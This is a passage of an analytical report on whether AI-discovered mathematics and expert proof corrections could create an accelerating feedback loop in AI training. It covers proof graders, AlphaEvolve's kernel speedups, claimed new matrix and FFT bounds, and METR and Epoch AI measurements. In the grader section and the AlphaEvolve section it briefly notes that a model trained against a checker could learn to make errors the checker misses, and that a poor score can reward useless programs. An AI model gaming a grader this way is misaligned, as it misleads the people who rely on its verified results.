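The method saves considerable work, but not enough to make up for a large fall in the share of correct proofs. Adding more votes to the older method soon stopped helping, as expected if a model keeps missing the same errors. The researchers deliberately used weak models, so stronger ones should do better. They also chose each cut-off using correct proofs from the test itself, so the results are somewhat better than they would be in practice.

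With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions still held after corrections, so a reward based only on whether the main theorem is true would not have penalized the mistakes.

Barkallah and colleagues tried a different remedy. They had a model rewrite each proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked the blocks one at a time. In one olympiad proof, an early block showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later block treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, and the mistake was easy to see once the two statements were side by side. On 16 First Proof solutions with 24 known errors, the method found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with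 54% for a model that read the whole proof, a difference of about three errors.

Both methods check finished proofs, and neither group used its checker to reward a model that writes proofs. A model trained against either checker could still learn to make the errors that the checker misses.

Scoring can also discourage wrong proofs. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, a wrong answer could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the test account for the burden of reading wrong proofs. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, a system should submit only when its proof is more likely than not to be right. Anthropic's system declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical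 Discovery* (2026). Its caution meant giving up possible points, since other systems solved all five problems it skipped.

The best system in that round, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. But First Proof (2026) reports that a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't make correct answers easier to read, so experts may still need a long time to confirm that a proof is right.

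Some proofs are now too long to read in practice. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof within a day, and that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, a far smaller job than refereeing the argument.

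Where no formal proof exists, Idrissi recommends continuing to audit even systems with a good record, since an update or a new subject could change how well they work. Training against a grader could do the same. To measure its effect, a developer could ask experts to check a random sample of the proofs that the grader passes after training. If a third of the proofs that passed were wrong, a sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about nine percentage points. The developer would have to repeat the audit after each round of training, and the proofs would take experts longer to check as the problems got harder.

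## Mathematical results that make AI training cheaper

Mathematics can also improve AI without expert corrections, by speeding up a calculation that takes up much of training.

Matrix multiplication is the obvious target because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers that represent a token and multiplies them by a matrix of weights. If the matrix has d × d weights and a batch contains T tokens, the layer's output has T × d numbers. Each one takes d multiplications, so the total is T × d². Training needs two more matrix products of the same size, one to calculate the weight changes and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. With d = 8,192, the three products take about 24,600 multiplications for each number in the output, while most other steps take only a few operations. Matrix products take up a smaller share of the running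 time than of the arithmetic, because chips also spend time moving data.

### How AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve search for algorithms

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by adding and subtracting entries before multiplying them. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can apply the method again to multiply the blocks. For n × n matrices with n = 2^k, the schoolbook method takes 8^k = n³ products and Strassen's takes 7^k, or about n^2.807. The power of n is called the exponent.

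Chen and Jiang describe how DeepMind's AlphaTensor, in 2022, turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a game. A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, records which products of entries each output needs. For 2 × 2 matrices, this tensor is 4 × 4 × 4. In each move, AlphaTensor chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the tensor. The game ends when only zeros are left, so the number of moves equals the number of multiplications. AlphaTensor was trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for shorter games, and used a tree search to look ahead.

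Anyone can check a finished game by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the original tensor. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. But the new method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for training a neural network.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle of four steps:

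1. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt.
2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, with easy tests before hard ones, and promising programs go into the database.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods by adjusting numbers in small steps, rather than editing a method directly. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points. It recorded the fewest multiplications needed by any method the program found, and how often the program found a method that good. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that any method it accepted was exact.

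AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. Multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix now takes 90 multiplications of individual numbers, down from 93. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that takes 48, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 56 years. It did not improve on the record of 23 for 3 × 3 matrices, and nobody knows the minimum.

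The search also worked less well when Novikov and colleagues replaced its mixture of Gemini models with one small model. A better language model should therefore find better algorithms. For a feedback loop, those algorithms would also have to make training cheaper.

### Why chips seldom benefit from fewer products

A program can apply the 48-product method recursively to blocks, as it can Strassen's. Multiplying two n × n matrices with n = 4^k then takes 48^k products, which lowers the exponent of n from Strassen's 2.807 to log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 68.7 billion products, Strassen's takes 13.8 billion and the 48-product method takes 12.2 billion.

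Almost all AI training still multiplies matrices by the schoolbook method. Strassen's method would cut the work by 80% if only multiplications counted, but the additions it uses in place of some multiplications take a lot of time on modern chips.

Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and moves 3 × 10¹² bytes a second to or from its main memory. Splitting the 4,096-wide matrices into four blocks each and using Strassen's method once saves one product of two blocks, which would take about 17 microseconds. In its original form, the method also needs 14 extra additions of blocks. Each addition reads two blocks and writes a third, so at two bytes per number the 14 additions take about 117 microseconds, roughly seven times as long as the product they replace. Software can avoid some of this memory traffic by combining additions with products. Larger blocks also help, but on these figures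 the time saved equals the time added only when the matrices are about 28,000 numbers wide.

Rounding is another problem. Developers train with low-precision numbers to save time, and adding entries before multiplying them can make rounding errors larger. AI chips also have circuits designed to multiply small matrix blocks by the schoolbook method.

Another drawback of AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 method is that it uses complex numbers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For matrices of real numbers, as in training, he therefore puts the method's 48 products at somewhere between 50 and 144 real multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. A version without complex numbers would avoid this problem but not the extra additions.

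### What a 23% faster kernel saved

Novikov and colleagues made Gemini cheaper to train by using AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel (a small program that runs one operation on a chip) that Google used for matrix multiplication in training. The saving did not come from a new multiplication method.

Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so a kernel divides them into tiles. If the kernel cuts two 4,096-wide matrices into square tiles 128 numbers wide, the chip reads each number from main memory 32 times. Tiles twice as wide halve the reading, but they may not fit, and the best size also depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing candidates on Google's chips. It used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. A new rule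 could not make the answers wrong, because it changed only how the kernel divided the work.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These two figures give a rough idea of how much of the training time the kernel took up. If a calculation takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

saving = f(1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187. A saving of 0.01 therefore gives f ≈ 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. But "faster" is ambiguous. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had optimised the kernel's running time by 23%. If he meant that it ran in 23% less time, the share was 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4%. The 1% is also rounded, so the share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

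Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel could have saved only about 5% of training time. That figure covers only this kernel, and training uses other kernels for matrix multiplication as well. Speeding up calculations that took 60% of training time by the same 23% would save about 11%.

Engineers chose the kernel, set up the timing tests and supplied the rule that AlphaEvolve had to beat. Novikov and colleagues report that the search took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement that the engineering had taken weeks. Davis found the practical gains impressive but said he had too little information to evaluate them. He asked the company to publish the human time, number of attempts and computation its results had required.

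*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that for some problems experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. A badly chosen score can reward a program that does well on the test but is useless otherwise.

### Other AI-found improvements

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

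−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, among other considerations. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of processor capacity with little memory to go with it. After testing the rule in a simulator and on recent workloads, Google introduced it everywhere, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Some of that capacity may go to training, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how much.

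The AlphaEvolve paper reports two more improvements with less certain effects on training. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Other design software found the same simplification later in the process, so the chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup of a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. Human experts checked that the new kernel was correct for every input. The kernel was for running a finished model, but reinforcement learning also involves running the model to produce attempts, so similar speedups could make that training cheaper too.

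More recent work has improved the search itself. In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed and had it rewrite the rules that decide which earlier attempts to develop further. To avoid running a new search for each test of the rules, they replayed records of old ones. On two kernel problems, the revised rules produced kernels of about the same speed with roughly half as many attempts. On two others, they produced kernels 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast on a similar budget. These were benchmark problems, one of them based on an old image-recognition network, and the researchers don't report using the kernels to train a model.

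An improved optimiser could have a much larger effect than a faster kernel. An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each weight, into a change in the weights. A rule that reached the same result in 10% fewer steps, with the same compute per step, would save 10% of the compute for the whole run. Novikov and colleagues cite a 2023 Google paper, *Symbolic discovery of optimization algorithms*, as an earlier success for evolutionary search. The paper introduced Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search over programs. For each weight, Lion uses only the sign of a weighted average of recent gradients, and it needs less memory than Adam, the usual choice. People designed the search and simplified the program it found.

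Optimisers are harder to search for than kernels. An evaluator can time a kernel in moments, but it has to train models to judge an optimiser, and an optimiser that works well on small models may lose its advantage on large ones. We don't know whether any leading model was trained with an optimiser that AI found.

Companies may be making many such improvements without publishing them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. But that figure is a total, so it doesn't show how much of the work made training cheaper or how much was mathematical.

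### OpenAI's faster Fourier transform

In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models found algorithms that matter far more to theorists than anything AlphaEvolve had found. One group of these algorithms concerns the Fourier transform, which turns n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes about n log n operations.

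The first result, in October, reduced the FFT's operation count from n log n to n(log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026) called it amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now" in *Faster Fourier Transform*. For n = 2²⁰, about a million samples, log₂ n is 20 and the FFT takes about 21 million operations. The new formula lowers that by about six millionths of an operation.

The second result, in November, was much stronger. OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of log n, and that no method can improve on n√(log n) by more than a constant factor. For n = 2²⁰, n√(log n) is smaller than n log n by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Lean has checked the proof.

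The factor of 4.5 leaves out the constants. An algorithm that takes "about n√(log n)" operations may take 3n√(log n) or a million times n√(log n). Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that OpenAI gives no explicit constant and no working program. If the constant were ten times the FFT's, the new method would be faster only for more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) samples, because √(log₂ n) would have to exceed 10.

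The proof also counts only weighted sums of two numbers, not the movement of data, and it sets no limit on the size or precision of the weights. A real FFT program spends much of its time on memory access, so even a small constant wouldn't guarantee a faster program.

A faster Fourier transform would probably save little in training language models. In the standard design, the transformer, training time goes to matrix products and no Fourier transform is needed, so f, the share of time spent on the transform in the formula for savings, is close to 0. If the Fourier transform took 1% of the time and became 4.5 times as fast, the saving would be 0.8%.

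There are exceptions, such as the GPT-like models that Hazy Research (2023), a group at Stanford, has explained how to build. These combine information from different tokens with convolutions, a kind of weighted sum that the FFT can compute quickly. If Fourier transforms took half of such a model's training time, the same speed-up would cut the training time by 39%. But the developer would first need a practical version of the algorithm, and the model would have to be good enough to compete with a transformer.

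### What the 9/4 exponent means for training

Matrix multiplication takes up far more of training than the Fourier transform does, so OpenAI's results on its exponent look more promising. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, but with methods far too complicated to use. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it released a proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the upper bound. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

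For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices (n = 4,096), n^2.25 is about 134 million, 512 times less than the 68.7 billion products in the schoolbook method. Whether the new method is usable depends on its constant. If it takes C × n^2.25 operations, it needs fewer than n³ only when n^0.75 is larger than C. If C is a million, n would have to be above 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per number. In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) describes most of the recent AI-found algorithms as "galactic", meaning that their constants are too large for them to matter at any practical size.

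The lower bound also doesn't rule out better methods for particular matrix sizes. It requires at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 × 4 matrices, that means at least 12, while the best known method uses 48. For the 4,096-wide matrices, the bound allows a method with a thousand times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook one. Engineers looking for such methods would still run into the same problem with additions and memory.

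### Theory that guides training, and pure theorems

Developers can also save money by using mathematics to choose training settings, rather than wasting runs on ones that fail. For example, gradient descent on the function ax²/2, whose gradient is ax, turns x into (1 − ha)x at each step, where h is the step size. This shrinks x towards the minimum at 0 only if h is between 0 and 2/a. With a = 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, but a step size of 0.25 multiplies x by −1.5 each time, so x moves further and further from the minimum.

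The error of a neural network is a far more complicated function of its weights, so such theorems usually give developers ideas that they still have to test. Ryu's result about Nesterov's algorithm, which is one of these theorems, may help researchers design optimisers, but nobody has reported that it made a training run cheaper.

Most of the mathematics that AI produces doesn't make training cheaper. The result that a forced fluid can blow up doesn't speed up any calculation in a language model, and neither does the proof about just finite presentations that Lackenby repaired. Such theorems could still be used to train a later model, if Lean or an expert has checked them, or to test it.

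OpenAI already uses open problems as tests. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's collection of 730 manuscripts came mainly from an evaluation in which an unreleased model received about 4,000 research questions. Each question that made it into the collection took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. School competitions can no longer distinguish the best models, so developers need harder problems to find out whether a change in training has worked. An open problem works as a test only until its solution is published, because later models may have been trained on that solution.

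## Whether the feedback loop accelerates progress

A feedback loop accelerates progress only if each round of corrections raises the model's score by more than the one before. If the score rises only once, or by the same amount every round, the model improves but progress doesn't accelerate.

Suppose the first round of corrections gains g, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before it. After n rounds the total gain is

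g(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

If r is below 1, the gains shrink each round and the total levels off at g/(1 − r). If r is 1, the total grows by g each round. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table shows the total after five rounds with g = 5%.

| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 9.7 |
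| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 | 8.64 | 10.37 | 37.2 |

With r = 0.5, the total can never pass 10%. But after two rounds the totals in the three cases are only 7.5%, 10% and 11%, so it takes several rounds to tell a loop whose gains are shrinking from one whose gains are growing.

The model also measures gains per round rather than per month. If r is 1.2 but each round takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the gain per month falls by a fifth from one round to the next. If r is 0.9 but each round takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the gain per month rises by an eighth.

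### What sets r for expert corrections

The gain from a round depends on how many hours experts spend, how many corrections they make per hour, and how much each correction improves the model. Suppose that from one round to the next the hours grow by 10%, and each correction takes 25% longer and improves the model 10% less. Then the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one is r = 1.1 × (1/1.25) × 0.9, or about 0.79, and the total gain of a loop that starts with a 5% gain levels off at about 24%. To keep r at 1, the hours would have to grow by 39% a round, or more than fivefold over five rounds.

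Experts' time is already scarce. If an expert needs 20 hours to read each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, reading them all once would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. First Proof used two or three referees for each solution, and doing the same for these manuscripts would double or triple the total.

Producing the proofs costs much less than having experts check them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the token cost of ten new results at roughly $2,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay an expert to read one manuscript. The 125 proofs and counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected cost about $400 in all, judging by the median cost of an attempt. Checking them at even two hours each would take experts 250 hours and cost about 60 times as much as generating them.

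A developer can pay experts for more hours, but only a few people may be able to referee a proof in a narrow field, and training more referees takes years. Proofs also take longer to check as models improve. DeepSeek found this when its graders had to look for subtler errors.

The value of each correction tends to fall as well, because the first ones fix the most common mistakes. If one kind of error spoils 20% of a model's proofs, another 5% and another 1%, removing them in that order gains at most 20, 5 and 1 percentage points. This decline isn't inevitable, because a better model can attempt harder problems, where it makes new mistakes worth correcting. It might also write more clearly or point out its own weak steps, which would save its readers time.

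Delay further reduces a correction's value because newer models may no longer make the mistake, especially if they improve quickly through other training. If a developer releases a model every three months and each release removes half of the previous model's mistakes through other training, a correction that waits a year to enter a training run has a one-in-sixteen chance of still being needed.

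### How far graders and Lean remove the limit

Trained graders can keep expert hours from growing with the number of proofs. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labels completely replaced human annotators. A careful developer would still have experts audit a sample, but at 20 hours per proof, auditing 100 proofs takes 2,000 hours whether the grader has passed a thousand proofs or a million.

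Lean proofs reduce the reading even more. OpenAI's model also formalised its ten August results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, anyone checking the translation needs to read only twelve statements instead of 249 pages. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If the same share of the manuscripts needed no refereeing, refereeing the rest would take about 8,400 hours. Experts would still have to check that the formal statements match the intended problems.

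These savings change the kind of feedback loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change from those in which a program supplies the feedback signal and people audit the results. Nearly all the work they survey is of the second kind. They also find that the improvements demonstrated so far are strongest where the signal is most reliable. Formal verifiers are the most reliable source, and a model's assessment of itself is the least.

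The experts' grades may have made DeepSeek's first gains larger, but whether later gains grew or shrank depended on how well the trained grader kept up with the proof writer. If such a loop accelerated, it would be evidence that AI can improve itself through mathematics, but not that mathematicians' corrections caused the acceleration. People would still help choose the problems. Chen, Wang and Qu treat deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate bottleneck that better verification doesn't remove.

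### Scores on research-level mathematics

First Proof's three rounds in 2026 are the closest thing to a dated series of scores on research proofs.

| Round | What was counted | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | At least five, probably |
| Second, 2026 | Problems with a passing solution from any of four systems | At least seven |
| Third, October 2026 | The best system, ProofCouncil | Nine |

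Taken at face value, the First Proof scores rise by two problems a round, which is steady improvement. However, the problems, systems and rules changed each time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports the first score, which rests on the opinion of experts the company consulted, while independent referees graded the second round. Chance also affects the scores, because a system with a 70% probability of solving each problem would typically score anywhere from five to nine. The test has little room left to show acceleration, since the best system is one problem short of a perfect score.

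Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, deals with such ceilings by combining several tests into a mathematics index. The index includes school-competition problems and FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level. Each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability θ answers it correctly with probability

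σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in preference training. With a = 1, raising a model's ability from b to b + 1 lifts its chance of success from 50% to 73%, and raising it by another 1 lifts the chance to 88%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less and less to a percentage score near the top, and the index corrects for this.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and three other measures of capability, and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Mathematics, software time horizons and a general capabilities index had all accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, predicted best across them. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. In the simple model, both lines have r = 1, and the line for reasoning models has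 a larger g. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well, so the analysis can't rule out continuing acceleration.

Expert corrections of AI-assisted research probably didn't start this acceleration. It began when reasoning models arrived in 2024, before AI was producing many research proofs for mathematicians to correct, though paid annotation may have contributed. Epoch AI suggests heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer as causes, but can't separate their effects. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on tasks like these, so the result is consistent with reinforcement learning being a cause, but the measure included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

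### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for acceleration at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's general capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

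METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.18. A mathematician's correction is human work, so it presumably belongs to the 0.18, along with any effect of hiring more researchers. METR didn't estimate the contribution of corrections, and the index doesn't measure mathematics separately.

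The evidence for the 80% figure is hard to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

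The shape of the trend is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived could explain the results from public models alone, but that this explanation no longer works once unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the data and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fit well. A jump from a new model family needn't recur, so it is weaker evidence for a loop than a steeper trend. Under either interpretation, the rate needn't keep rising, as it would if r were above 1.

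Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a steady doubling of the rate of progress would be hard to achieve. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

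Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple version, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, discovering algorithms three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so the labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that the increase needed today is roughly tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI gives them an increase of about twelvefold. Developers can add AI labour on this scale by running more copies, but the supply of expert mathematicians can't grow like that. If the gain from a round also grew with the square root of expert hours, doubling those hours would raise it by only 41%.

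### What time horizons measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's second November report, estimates the time horizons of public models from several companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon now doubles about every 110 days.

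The doubling time used to be longer, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. A doubling every 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, compared with 10 for a doubling every 110 days. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by November 2026, so some of the change since 2025 may come from the changes to the test.

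The same report, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), also describes two tasks that required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has raised scores mainly where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, expert corrections would be most valuable for the judgements that a program can't check, and the time-horizon trend contains little information about those.

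### An agent that improved its own code

Establishing that r is above 1 requires showing that a system's ability to make improvements is growing, not just that the system is getting better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that an unchanging method can produce a series of better agents.

The company Weco AI tested this directly in an experiment in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two agents. An inner agent tries to improve code for machine-learning and optimisation tasks on a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher on hidden data than any previous version. The language models' weights do not change during this process.

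Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven succeeded. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent the company's engineers developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike the tasks used to select it. Luck in the grading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

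This is good evidence of repeated improvement, but not of acceleration. Five successful rewrites came in the first 50 attempts and only two in the remaining 49. Two further runs produced two and four successes. The engineers' agent was the outer agent throughout the main run, so the improved agents weren't yet producing the improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, which compared an improved agent with the engineers' agent in the outer role. Both tried to improve the same inner agent. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The tasks didn't include proving theorems, and no expert corrected the agents' work.

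### Separating corrections from other causes

Mathematics scores could have risen for many reasons other than expert corrections. Developers have used more compute to train and run models. They have also added data that needs no expert, such as proofs that Lean has checked, and improved their training algorithms. Some of these algorithmic improvements were found by AI, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, but one cut of that size is far too small to double a developer's pace. Scores can even rise without further training, as the AI co-mathematician's did on FrontierMath.

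An experiment could separate these causes by training several copies of one model with the same compute and algorithm. In each round, experts would spend a fixed number of hours correcting one copy's proofs. A second copy would learn from a model's corrections instead, and a third would get extra practice on problems with known answers. Repeating the comparison with more compute, and again with a better algorithm, would show whether either change makes corrections more or less useful.

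The developer could then estimate r from how fast the gap grows between the copy with expert corrections and the one with extra practice. If the gap were 5 points after one round, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, the corrections would have added 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, so r would be 0.5. Gaps of 5, 11 and 18.2 points would mean r was 1.2.

Measuring such gaps would take a large test. If two models each solve about half of 200 new problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 points, as large as the first gain. With 5,000 problems, the error falls to 1 point. Experts couldn't grade that many proofs, so most of the problems would need known answers or Lean statements. The developer would also have to repeat each training run, since three runs per agent weren't enough for AIDE².

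A cheaper version would adapt the ignition test to mathematics. Experts would spend equal time correcting proofs from the first-round and third-round models, and the developer would train each model on the corrections to its own proofs. If the earlier model gained 5 points and the later one 3.2, the gain per expert hour would have fallen by about a fifth per round. Expert hours would then have to grow by 25% a round to keep progress steady.
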